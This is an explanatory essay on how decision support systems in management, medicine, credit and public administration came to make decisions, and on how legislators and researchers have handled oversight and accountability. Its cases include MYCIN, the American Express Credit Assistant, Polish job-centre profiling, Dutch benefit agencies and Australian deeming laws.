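# How decision support systems came to take over tasks and institutions, and how they are overseen

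## When does a decision aid become the decider?

A decision support system is software that gives information or advice to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors use these systems when prescribing, lenders when assessing loan applications, and benefit offices when sorting claims. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Many systems introduced to support decisions later came to make them. Sometimes a legislature or a board openly chose this. In other cases, the officials in charge gradually stopped deciding, and nobody recorded the change. Since 2025, governments and firms have also drawn up plans to hand whole services to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools.

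It is often hard to tell whether a system advises or decides, because its name, official procedure and daily use may not match.

### What "support" meant

The idea of decision support grew out of a complaint about business computing. Computers spread quickly through industrial companies between 1955 and 1970, but Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), two management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought managers had got very little out of them. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, they blamed the lack of any scheme for classifying managers' decisions, and proposed one.

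Gorry and Scott Morton took one side of their grid from the Harvard management scholar Robert Anthony, who divided managerial work into strategic planning (choosing an organisation's objectives, resources and policies), management control (making sure people use those resources well) and operational control (making sure specific tasks get done). They took the other side from Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems and split a decision into three phases: noticing that something calls for a decision ("intelligence"), working out the possible responses ("design") and choosing among them ("choice"). Gorry and Scott Morton called a decision structured if someone can write down a rule for each phase, and unstructured if no phase has such a rule. Reordering stock is the standard example of a structured decision. When the stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity and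 the order goes out.

| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Entering customer orders; reordering stock | Analysing budget variances; short-term forecasts | Choosing the mix of a tanker fleet; siting a factory |
| **Unstructured** | Scheduling jobs on machines; managing a project's costs | Preparing a budget; planning sales and production | Mergers; new products |

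Semi-structured decisions lie between the two rows, with rules for some phases and none for the others. The two researchers saw the most promise for interactive terminals in these decisions. The computer could handle the phases that had rules while the manager supplied judgement for the rest, so the design needed a person. They used the term "Management Decision Systems" in their working paper and introduced "decision support system" in the published article. Konsynski, Stohr and McGee (1992), in *A Review and Critique of DSS*, treat "support" as the key word in that name, since the systems were meant to extend managers' abilities without replacing them. They contrast these systems with expert systems, which apply hand-written rules taken from specialists and succeed most fully when they replace the human decision maker.

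Gorry and Scott Morton did not expect the boundary between the rows to stay fixed. Well-paid middle managers had once decided when to reorder stock, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. They observed that building a support system speeds up this movement, because the analyst has to work out how the manager decides, and part of that method can then be programmed. They did not see this as a threat to managers, since ten more problems were waiting for every one solved. That may well hold for a senior executive, but it is less reassuring for a benefits officer whose job consists largely of making one kind of decision.

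The term "decision support" was used loosely almost from the start. *Improving Management Effectiveness Through Decision Support Systems* (1981), by the market research firm INPUT, describes a conference where the keynote speaker said inventory systems did not count because they ran almost automatically. Two invited speakers then presented inventory systems as examples of decision support. INPUT concluded that all three speakers had a point.

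### From advice to action

The grid sorts decisions by how far people can reduce them to rules. Researchers turned to work on pilots and plant operators to describe how much of a decision a machine has taken over. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. This definition applies to individual functions, and a single job contains many of them.

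In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten levels of automation, from no computer assistance to a computer that acts with no human involvement. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by separating four stages of a task (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). They pointed out that a system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. For office work, the ten levels can be reduced to about five: the system informs, recommends, acts unless someone vetoes, acts and then reports, or acts alone.

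Suppose a woman who has lost her job claims a housing allowance, and the income she declares is lower than the figure her former employer sent to the tax office. If the system only informs, it retrieves both figures and shows an official the difference. The official phones her, learns that the employer's figure includes a final payment for unused holiday, decides whether that counts as income, and writes down the reasons.

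If the system recommends a decision, the official's screen shows a proposed refusal and a button to approve it. Nothing happens until the official presses the button, and they can still telephone first. But the official is now checking a judgement instead of forming one, and the call has become an extra step.

If the system acts unless vetoed, its refusal of a claim waits in a queue and goes out after, say, five days unless the official picks it out and stops it. Doing nothing therefore has the same effect as refusing. If the system acts and then reports, the claimant already has her letter by the time the official sees her name on a weekly list. The official can reverse the refusal, but perhaps not before her rent is due. If the system acts alone, the official gets no list and sees the case only if the claimant complains, and then has to reconstruct the reasons from whatever records the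 software kept.

Formally, the aid becomes the decider in the step from recommendation to veto, when a refusal no longer needs a person to act and instead takes effect unless a person stops it. The four stages complicate this. If the software in the example retrieved only the employer's figure, the official would see no gap and have no reason to telephone, even though the system only provided information.

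Critics object that a single scale makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control, even though software can calculate an entitlement in full and still let an official inspect and change each input. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. The levels are useful for describing a procedure, but much less so for predicting how officials will behave under it.

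### Advisory on paper

A well-documented example of that gap is the system that Polish job centres used from 2014, which officially only made recommendations. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that the software scored each unemployed person on 24 items and assigned one of three profiles, which determined the help that the person could apply for. It put about two thirds of people in the second profile, which received most of the resources. Around 30 per cent were put in the third, meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them.

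A clerk could accept or override the computer's profile. Clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases according to early statistics, and in fewer than 4 in 100 according to another count. A low rate alone is weak evidence that clerks deferred to the computer, since clerks who read its advice and agreed with it would also rarely override it. But AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The procedure discouraged overrides too, because clerks had to write a justification only when they departed from the profile. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, may also have kept overrides low.

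Override counts can also understate clerks' influence, because some clerks steered the result by choosing their answers to the questionnaire, which didn't count as an override. Many offices treated the computer's result as final, while others used its profile as one part of a broader assessment. Whether the same software decided or only advised could therefore vary from town to town under the same law.

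The system displaced other people's judgement as well as the clerk's. The labour ministry had tuned the formula so that about 60 per cent of unemployed people would fall into the second profile and 20 per cent into each of the others. To that extent, a profile reflected a budget decision made in Warsaw before anyone had met the applicant.

To judge whether a decision aid has become the decider, it helps to ask how much time officials have for each case, what difficulties they face if they disagree with the system, and whether they can see enough to know when they should. The label "advisory" is less informative, but it has legal consequences because some protections apply only to "solely automated" decisions.

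### What a person can inspect

How much an official can see depends partly on the kind of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what the technology allows officials, auditors and citizens to do.

When a system uses hand-written rules, a person who has the code can read the rule that produced a result. Several US states, including Florida (ACCESS) and Texas (TIERS), use such systems to determine eligibility for benefits. Failures have typically come from rules that programmers coded wrongly or that distorted the policy. A careful reader can in principle find these errors, but in practice a system can have thousands of intersecting rules, too many for anyone to follow. The reader also needs access to the rules. The Polish system produced scores from points that people had set by hand, so its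 rules were readable in this sense, but the ministry kept them secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won a court case.

A statistical score uses weights that a computer has calculated from past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a method that combines weighted factors into a probability. An auditor can see from the weights which factors raise a family's score, but cannot tell from the weights alone whether the old case records treated families fairly.

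Even experts cannot read more complex machine-learning models, such as deep neural networks, in this way. Auditors have to test them from outside by feeding in cases and comparing the results. Amazon trained a recruitment model on ten years of résumés, and it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. There was no single rule that an engineer could find and delete, and Amazon later scrapped the model.

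Large language models make more of the evidence unavailable, because an outside company usually trains them and an agency that rents one may be unable to examine the training data. The agency can ask the model to explain an answer, but Rystrøm and colleagues caution that the explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. With an AI agent, the agency also needs to inspect which records the agent opened, what it sent, and in what order. Checking the final result may come too late, so someone has to monitor the agent while it runs. There are still few public examples, but Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-written rules, so that a language model can direct queries to state databases.

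Researchers often blur these differences. In a sample of 91 much-cited papers on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues judged that 41 per cent drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. We may learn very little about an AI agent from a finding about a benefit rule that people can read.

### Safety, reliability, accountability and oversight

Inspection checks a system for several qualities, including safety and reliability, and a system can have one but lack another. Safety here means that the system does not seriously harm the people it affects, whether it works as intended or breaks down. Reliability is how often it gives the right result under the conditions in which people use it.

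A perfectly reliable system can still be unsafe. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone who has been continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave. Even if the software applied that rule correctly every time, a named director answered for it, and staff could suspend it, those women would still lose their income.

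New York City's MyCity chatbot is an example of a reliability failure. The city launched it to guide business owners through local regulations, but it gave them the incorrect answer that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city was clearly responsible for the service and could correct or withdraw it. The answer would harm workers only if an employer acted on it, which would turn the reliability failure into a safety failure.

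Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The Polish law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the computer had reached their profile or to challenge it. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that an Austrian profiling system also gave people no way to appeal. The Polish law would have failed on accountability even if every profile had been correct and harmless, because people still could not find out the reasons for their profile. Many people in Poland did complain through general administrative law, so they had some recourse outside the profiling rules.

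Oversight includes every way people monitor, correct, limit or stop a system. One is human review, in which a person checks the system's output on a single case before or after it takes effect. Others include audits, spending limits and the power to switch the system off. In a hypothetical pension office, software pays the right amounts for ten years while a minister answers for it in parliament. During those years, every employee who can work out a pension by hand retires, and nobody replaces them. No pensioner has lost money, but the office can no longer spot an error or work without the software.

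Some experimental evidence supports that worry. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. Performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This was a small laboratory study, so it does not show how large the effect would be in an office where staff have not done the work themselves for years.

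## Why were early advisory systems expected to take over decisions?

Gorry and Scott Morton wanted computers to help managers with decisions that could be only partly reduced to rules. In the 1950s other researchers had gone further and forecast that computers would take over managers' decisions, including those that seemed to need judgement. *Automatic Management*, an article in the second volume of the journal *Management Science*, predicted that scientific research would make management increasingly automatic.

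The best-known forecast was Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler's *Management in the 1980's*, published in the Harvard Business Review in 1958. They expected specialists to analyse a middle manager's job, write rules for it and pass the planning up to a small group at the top, and they compared this change to what work study had done on the factory floor. Many middle managers would lose pay and status, and companies that had spread decisions among their divisions would pull them back to head office. Myers (1965), in *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work*, explained why a computer might have this effect. Staff at lower levels must enter data in the form the system requires and follow its output, while people higher up decide how the system works.

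Herbert Simon went further in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?". Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes him as predicting that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". Simon added that how companies would use the machines could not be predicted from this ability and would depend on comparative advantage, meaning what each does relatively best. Suppose a computer makes investment decisions a hundred times faster than an executive and handles employees' grievances ten times faster, with equal quality. The company should then give the investments to the computer and the grievances to the executive. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), similarly argued that once programmers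 had solved the technical problems, the choice between person and computer would depend mainly on the economic and other consequences.

Simon was so confident about the technology because he thought judgement consists of rules too. Klahr and Leavitt, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, quote a 1958 paper in which Simon and Allen Newell observed that mathematicians had already turned some management decisions into routine calculation. Simon and Newell expected research on heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to narrow down a problem, to do the same for decisions that rested on intuition. On this view, an experienced manager follows rules that nobody has yet written down. The builders of expert systems later made much the same assumption and spent long hours interviewing specialists to uncover the rules.

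### What computers did to managers

Early evidence on the predictions was mixed. Myers cites a 1965 survey that counted nearly 5,000 computers in about 650 of the largest American corporations. Of the companies surveyed, 99 per cent used computers for accounting and 74 per cent for inventory control, but only 33 per cent for business forecasting.

One case he describes came close to what Leavitt and Whisler had in mind. A manufacturer with 25 parts depots moved its inventory records to a central computer in 1960. Each day the depots sent in about 80,000 cards recording receipts and shipments, and a program ordered some 13,000 kinds of part and allocated them to depots. The company cut 25 supervisory posts at the depots and added three at the divisional office. Before the change, clerks posted stock movements daily, so a depot manager knew at once what was on the shelves. Afterward, he learned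 what the day's figures meant five working days later at the earliest, and only after the divisional office did. He kept his job and title but no longer had the information he needed to make the decisions himself. Even in this case, the company left the 12,000 or so faster-selling parts to human buyers. Depot managers also saw some benefit, because the computer's reports made it harder for their rivals at other depots to exaggerate.

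A second study that Myers reports, based on interviews at eight companies, found no clear trend towards centralised decisions. In banking, decisions became less centralised, because junior staff with computer analyses no longer needed a senior official to review their investment decisions. Klahr and Leavitt were similarly cautious in about 1966. Looking back at his own forecast, Leavitt accepted that middle managers "have not been swept away", though he still expected programs to reach the upper levels of management later. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a later note in *Management Science*, concluded that it would, provided that automation meant planning systems, buying the latest machines or using more advanced mathematics, all of which a company could do while its managers still made the decisions.

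By the 1980s the forecast looked worse. Scott Morton and Rockart (1983), in *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, found little published evidence from almost a quarter of a century that Leavitt and Whisler had been right. This did not surprise them, because most systems up to then had only processed paperwork faster. The management writer Peter Drucker wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that few predictions had failed so quickly and so completely, because middle management began to boom just as the experts were announcing its end. In a later essay, *Slimming Management's Midriff*, he wrote that middle management in many companies had grown three or four times as fast as sales.

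Drucker's figures settle whether middle managers disappeared. As the depots show, the figures are weaker evidence on whether managers kept making their own decisions, because a company can employ more managers and still leave each one less to decide.

### MYCIN

Medicine was a harder test of the idea that programmers could turn a specialist's judgement into rules. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. Doctors often have to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism, and the wrong choice can kill the patient. The program eventually held about 500 rules taken from specialists. One was roughly: if the organism is gram-positive (it holds a particular laboratory stain), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

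MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To find out whether the patient had an infection that needed treatment, it searched for rules with conclusions on that question, then for rules that could establish those rules' conditions. If no rule could supply a fact, the program prompted the doctor for it. The doctor could type WHY to see which rule had led to a question, or HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion.

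The figure of 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and +1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly a specialist thought the evidence supported the conclusion. If the least certain of the rule's conditions had a certainty of only 0.8, MYCIN multiplied the two numbers and the rule contributed 0.56. If a second rule pointed to the same organism with a strength of 0.5, the program closed half of the remaining gap to 1:

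0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78

This let MYCIN combine uncertain evidence without needing statistics that nobody had collected. But it could overstate the strength of the evidence when two rules relied on closely related findings, because the formula treated each rule as separate evidence. Once the program had a list of likely organisms, another procedure picked a small set of drugs to cover them all.

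*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), by Victor Yu and colleagues, tested MYCIN's advice on ten cases of meningitis. Each case had ten treatments to compare: MYCIN's, the one the patient had actually received, and those proposed by five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside meningitis experts judged the treatments without knowing who had prescribed them. They rated MYCIN's acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five specialists and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN's treatments also covered every treatable organism.

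Eight experts rated ten cases, so each prescriber received 80 ratings, and MYCIN beat the best specialist by two. This shows that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists on this narrow problem, but not that it was better. The low scores for all prescribers also suggest that the experts disagreed about good treatment. Because the experts saw only the prescriptions, the trial could not show whether a doctor using MYCIN would have noticed when it was wrong.

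MYCIN never entered routine care. Peter Jackson's textbook *Introduction to Expert Systems* gives practical reasons: the rules covered only part of the field of infectious disease, the program needed more computing power than most hospitals could afford, and doctors disliked typing at a terminal. A consultation could take half an hour, much of it spent entering facts already in the patient's notes. It was also unclear who would be liable if a doctor followed bad advice. These problems had little to do with the quality of the prescriptions, which was all the trial had measured.

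### Tax rules in code

Tax looked more promising in some ways, because legislators had already written the rules down. In 1977 the American legal scholar Thorne McCarty described TAXMAN, a program that compared a description of a company reorganisation (who owned which shares, and what each party handed over) with the definitions in the US tax code to work out whether the deal was one of the tax-free types. It could apply the definitions but worked poorly on the tests that judges had added, such as whether a deal had a genuine business purpose, because these have no fixed list of conditions.

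Robert Michaelsen's TAXADVISOR, from the early 1980s, dealt with estate planning for wealthy clients. Michaelsen built it with EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN that kept the reasoning method without the medical knowledge, and added rules about trusts, gifts and life insurance. Both tax programs were research prototypes that advised professionals and did not assess anyone's tax.

### American Express

American Express openly let an expert system, the Authorizer's Assistant, make decisions. The company's main computer approved most card purchases automatically and referred the doubtful ones to staff called authorisers. From 1989, the Authorizer's Assistant handled these referrals first. It settled those it could and acted as a decision support system for the rest, passing them to an authoriser with advice and a recommendation.

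Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson (1992), in *The Credit Assistant*, describe the company's second such system, which went into use across the United States in December 1991. Statistical models picked out existing accounts that might be a credit risk or a target of fraud, for instance because of late payments, and put them in a queue. When an analyst opened a case, the Credit Assistant displayed the relevant facts and recommended a step, from another look in a few weeks to cancelling the card. Analysts had previously needed an average of 22 computer transactions to settle a case. The new system gathered the data, annotated the account and gave its advice in a single transaction.

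The rules also tracked each case over time. An account could stay under review for weeks, and many analysts might handle it. If an analyst could not reach the customer by telephone, the system advised whether to write or call again and chose the date for the account to return to the queue. It also accounted for state law, since a debt collection method that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine.

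These functions were all advisory, but Dzierzanowski and colleagues also list a control panel for managers among the system's strengths. If the number of cases was unexpectedly high, a manager could give the Credit Assistant more authority, and it would resolve certain cases with no person involved. Planned extensions would also let it decide some cases, write to customers and request more information by itself. Whether a person reviewed an account could therefore depend on how busy the office was that day, and two customers with identical records might be treated differently as a result.

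Even when little was happening, the system's rules determined which facts the analyst saw. Dzierzanowski and colleagues present this as a solution to information overload. It probably did save analysts from searching through records, but it also limited what they could question.

The company had clear reasons to give the system more authority. It wanted to handle more business without a matching rise in costs, apply its policies consistently and spend less time on training. "Referral reduction" was an explicit goal. Two American Express employees and one from Inference, which supplied the programming tool, wrote the account. It gives no figures on how often the system was wrong or how often managers increased its authority.

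American Express also had several advantages that Stanford's doctors lacked. Its computers already held the customer data, so nobody had to type in a case history. The company wrote its own credit policy and could decide what counted as a right answer. It also received the savings and could accept some mistakes as a business expense, which a hospital treating meningitis could not.

### A demonstrator for benefit offices

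The British government took a more cautious approach to social security. Its Alvey programme, which funded research on advanced computing during the 1980s, included four large demonstrator projects. In one five-year project, companies and universities worked to develop the kind of decision support systems that the Department of Health and Social Security could use. In July 1985 a minister told Parliament that the department was taking part in this work on benefit assessment, but that its use of expert systems was "not yet so widespread" as its use of computer modelling (Hansard, 1985).

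The partners wanted to learn how to build such software and to have examples to show, and did not intend to put the results into service. British law at the time gave the decision on each claim to an adjudication officer, a civil servant who had to apply the statute to the facts, so a program could help the officer but could not legally replace one. American Express, which needed nobody's permission to let the software decide, took 18 months to get the Credit Assistant from idea to use.

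### The warnings

By the end of the 1980s, some British researchers were worried about systems that acted alone. A working party under the philosopher Margaret Boden wrote *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, which the Council for Science and Society, an independent body, published in 1989. Tebbutt (1989), in *Expert systems present a moral maze*, summarised it for computer dealers, who might soon be selling such programs. The working party approved of systems that guide people without taking away their autonomy and responsibility, such as one that helps a benefits employee find a way through the regulations. It considered systems that control equipment without human intervention the worst kind, and counted computers that trade with each other among them. The market would "sink like a rock" if all of these computers tried to sell and none were buying.

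The report also set out five ways in which a knowledge-based system can fail, all of which could apply in a benefits office:

- The information in it is wrong.
- The rules it applies to that information are unreliable.
- It uses a term in a different sense from the user. An official may not count a final payment for unused holiday as income, for example, while the program does.
- It receives an input that its designers did not expect.
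- The people affected by its conclusions do not share the values built into it.

Better programming can help with the first four. It cannot settle the fifth, which is a disagreement about policy.

The usual reply to such worries was that an expert system, unlike a person acting on instinct, can display its reasoning. J. E. Nicholls, a computer scientist at Oxford, doubted that this would help. In *Book reviews*, his review of the Boden report, he wrote that few users would be able to evaluate a chain of reasoning, and that seeing one would mostly strengthen their belief that the system was right. He thought the danger was greater than with ordinary software because the designers of expert systems made them seem natural and human. Nicholls offered no experimental evidence, but his objection applies to MYCIN's HOW command. A specialist in infections could have spotted a bad rule, but the junior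 doctors who most needed the program were the least able to check it.

Nicholls welcomed the report's recommendations on control but found some vague or impractical. He feared that developers would ignore them in the rush to install new systems.

John Fox, who built medical decision systems at a cancer research institute in London, asked what abilities a system would need before anyone could rely on it. In *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990), he thought that copying experts was a poor foundation, since decades of psychological research had shown that experts misjudge probabilities and forget things. But good experts also know which facts matter, when to make an exception to a rule, and which decisions to leave alone, and the programs lacked these abilities.

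From this, Fox drew two sets of requirements. The performance requirements concern how well a system works when conditions change. It should make good decisions with poor data, identify what kind of decision the situation calls for, and change its aims as events develop. For example, if two income figures in a benefit claim conflict, a program built only to choose between payment and refusal will still choose one of them. A system that met Fox's requirements would identify that the first decision is whether to ask the employer about the difference.

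Under the requirements on responsibility, the people in charge must be able to find out why an error happened, and a skilled supervisor should be able to override the system where practical. Fox argued that they therefore need access to the options the system considered, the data and assumptions it used, and the purpose of the decision. The two sets of requirements conflict to some extent, because a system that can change its own aims is harder to supervise than one that follows a fixed procedure. He concluded that even a clever combination of logic and probability was not an adequate basis for fully autonomous decisions.

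Others put more weight on the setting. In *Guest Editorial*, the introduction to a journal issue on safety, Robertson (1997) wrote that occasional inaccuracies may be acceptable in systems that support operators rather than replace them. This is reasonable as long as the operator catches the inaccuracies. A system can therefore become less safe without any change to its rules. The Credit Assistant's error rate might have been tolerable while analysts checked each recommendation, but too high once a manager had given it more authority in order to clear a backlog.

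Fox and Subrata Das developed the engineering side in *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000), for which Simon wrote the foreword. They worked on software for real cancer patients and wanted design tools that could offer some guarantee of quality, as Fox (2001) explained when announcing the book in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*. Their answer was PROforma, a language for describing a clinical process in formal logic. A designer breaks the process into tasks, such as gathering information, choosing between options and acting. For each choice, the designer lists the candidates and the arguments for and against them, which gives a supervisor much of what Fox had asked for in 1990. Formal logic can show that the description is consistent and that the software follows it, but not that the medical knowledge is correct, so the first two failures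 on the Boden report's list remain possible.

### How the forecasts and warnings had fared by 2000

Simon's technical forecast, that computers would be able to do every job in an organisation by 1985, was still far from true in 2000. Leavitt and Whisler were wrong about middle management as a whole, but the process they described did occur in some places, such as the parts depots.

Simon's 1960 argument about comparative advantage did better, and Langlois thinks it holds up remarkably well. Machines took over clearly structured work, while people kept working in ambiguous situations, often turning messy facts into something a machine could process, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis. The American Express systems complicate this account because the Authorizer's Assistant handled exceptions that the routine system had referred to people. Software took the easier exceptions and left staff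 with the harder ones, so a job that consisted of dealing with ambiguity could still shrink.

The most serious warnings, about missiles and reactors, had not come true. The warning about trading had some support even before the report appeared. In the crash of October 1987, investors who followed computer models had added to the fall in share prices by selling, although people still placed many of the orders. Nicholls's doubt about displayed reasoning was still unresolved, because the MYCIN trial had not tested it and the American Express account does not cover it. His fear that developers would go ahead anyway seems better founded, because three years after the Boden report, American Express was presenting more authority for its software as a useful way to deal with a busy day.

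The forecasters had mostly focused on managers. By 2000, software had most clearly taken over decisions in large offices where staff had made the same kind of decision many times a day from data already on file. Lenders were using credit scores to decide routine applications, and software was deciding most student grants in the Netherlands.

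## How did tax and benefit offices come to let computers decide?

The Dutch student grants office handed its decisions to software over about twenty years, in steps that mostly looked like improvements to paperwork. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces these steps and compares them with changes in how Dutch traffic fines were handled.

### Student grants

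Officials at the State Student Grants Department once decided who was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how large it should be. They knew most of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. If a shopkeeper kept poor accounts, an official estimated the family's income. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky later called such employees street-level bureaucrats, because they deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion in how they apply rules to particular cases. The officials did not always use this discretion fairly. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education.

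Tax and benefit offices began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store files and print officials' decisions. But to automate one step, an office had to standardise the steps before it. To print letters from a template, officials had to sort their decisions into fixed categories. They could then assess more and more cases by a standard method, so the office knew exactly what information it needed and could collect it on a standard form. The number of applicants was also growing, which gave managers another reason to want uniform cases.

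By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and the official, who was still formally responsible, pressed a button to accept it. The Student Finance Act of 1986 set out the assessment in detail and ended the official's role in approving each decision. Staff at a new agency typed in the students' forms, and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person judged the case only if the student objected. From the 1990s students increasingly entered their own data, so the agency needed fewer typists, and it connected its system to tax and municipal records.

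Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of office:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the computer does** | Stores data | Assesses cases | Assesses cases, carries out decisions and communicates with citizens |
| **Staff involvement in an ordinary case** | Full | Partial | None |
| **Most important employees** | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
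| **Discretion in single cases** | Ample | Little | None |

Bovens and Zouridis's names for the agencies describe the work of the staff, not when the computer took over. They call the 1986 agency screen-level because its employees still entered forms, but its ordinary decisions were already automated.

### Traffic fines

Traffic fines changed much faster, because the legislature rewrote the law. Until 1990 the Netherlands treated speeding as a criminal matter, so someone had to judge each case. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him go with a warning. If the driver was given a ticket and did not pay, a prosecutor reviewed the case and could lower the fine or drop the case, which could then go to court if it was not dropped. The police and prosecutors began to computerise their records in the late 1970s, but people kept judging the cases for another decade.

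In 1990 the government moved ordinary traffic offences into administrative law and introduced one large information system for the whole process. A camera photographed the number plate, police clerks entered the data, and the computers of a central collection agency turned the files into fines and sent them out. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast was now the same whatever the reason. Previously, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might have paid less, but the new law did not allow this. Drivers could still appeal to a prosecutor, though few did. The agency did not want calls from the public, and at first its notices did not give a telephone number.

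In the grants office, technical changes gradually removed the officials' discretion, and legislation then made this official. For fines, the law itself removed the discretion, and computers took over the decisions at once.

Bovens and Zouridis expected similar changes in other large, centralised offices, especially where the law has an if/then form that a programmer can copy. A law that only lists the interests an official should weigh is much harder to automate. They also thought these changes required lawyers and system designers to work together, backed by managers who wanted efficiency. Once such an office has computers, its managers have more reason to centralise it and standardise its rules, which makes the next system easier to build. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether any of this would apply to teaching, nursing or policing.

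### Where the discretion went

In the earlier example of the housing allowance, an official had to decide whether a final payment for unused holiday counted as income. In an automated office, a programmer or policy lawyer decides this once, when defining "income" for the software, and the answer then applies to every claimant. A mistake therefore affects everyone to whom the rule applies, rather than only the cases one official handles. Bovens and Zouridis argue that these designers are the new equivalent of street-level bureaucrats, even though they never meet a student or a driver. The designers of the Dutch grants system, for example, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

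Bovens and Zouridis considered this work close to lawmaking and wanted parliament to be able to check it. They also proposed public access to the decision rules, and hardship clauses so that a person could consider a citizen's unusual circumstances. Dutch politicians had approved the investments and regulatory changes along the way, but had never openly debated whether they wanted such offices.

In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) revisited the thesis and concluded that it still described large tax and benefit offices well. One of their new cases was Dutch child benefit. When parents register a birth, the municipality's system notifies the benefit agency, whose software prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 a computer made 77 per cent of the decisions on these applications. Officials handled the rest, where the system had marked a possible fraud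 risk or the family's circumstances involved another country. The software also changes the payment when the child turns 6 or 12, and parents receive the underlying decision only if they request it.

Other researchers had found that employees kept more discretion than the 2002 article suggested. Inspectors, for instance, found ways to protect their discretion from software that restricted it. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose 2007 study Zouridis and colleagues discuss, argued that staff in system-level offices still interpret rules and make choices, but that this is now hidden. The Polish job centre clerks who steered a profile by choosing their answers to the questionnaire did something similar.

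Designers had gained freedom. The fines agency gave a small group of developers their own building, away from its main operations, where they worked on ideas for improving the software. Data analysts had also become influential, because the patterns they find help determine which citizens an agency checks. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve the changes, but a Dutch parliamentary inquiry had shown that politicians had little control over large computer projects.

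The 2020 chapter also reports that the decision rules were hard to publish because the child benefit and income tax systems had grown over so many years that even the agencies' own experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the software. Mistakes could spread, since other agencies used the income figure that the tax office's computer had determined. Some systems could not delete a wrong entry, so staff could only add a note that it was inaccurate.

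Two of the three authors were assessing their own thesis, and the new cases were again Dutch. There is strong evidence that routine decisions in these offices moved to software, but weaker evidence about how much discretion employees elsewhere have lost.

### Laws that let a computer decide

Legislation usually gives a minister, a department head or another official the power to decide. If software refuses a claim, it may be unclear whether anyone with the legal power to refuse it has done so.

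In the 1980s, British law gave each benefit claim to an adjudication officer to decide. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. The officer does not have to look at the claim.

In 2001, Australia added to its Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 a deeming provision, a law that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Section 6A lets the Secretary of the department arrange for computer programs to make any decision the Secretary may make under social security law. A program's decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary" (quoted by the law firm HWL Ebsworth in *Automated decision-making and administrative law*, 2021). The Secretary can therefore legally refuse a claim without having seen the claimant's file. The provision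 establishes who legally made the decision but doesn't ensure that the decision is correct.

Similar powers spread one act at a time. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), Australia's Attorney-General's Department counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, in fields including migration, biosecurity and aged care. Some only grant the power, while more recent ones tend to include safeguards. The royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt recovery scheme, strongly criticised this piecemeal approach.

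In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government on administrative law, surveyed how agencies used expert systems. The systems' many tasks included calculating benefit rates, selecting imported goods for inspection and ranking defence officers for promotion. Some made decisions themselves, while others only helped people make them. The council concluded that people should keep control of decisions and responsibility for them, as CIO Australia reported at the time. It set out 27 principles based on five values: lawfulness, procedural fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency.

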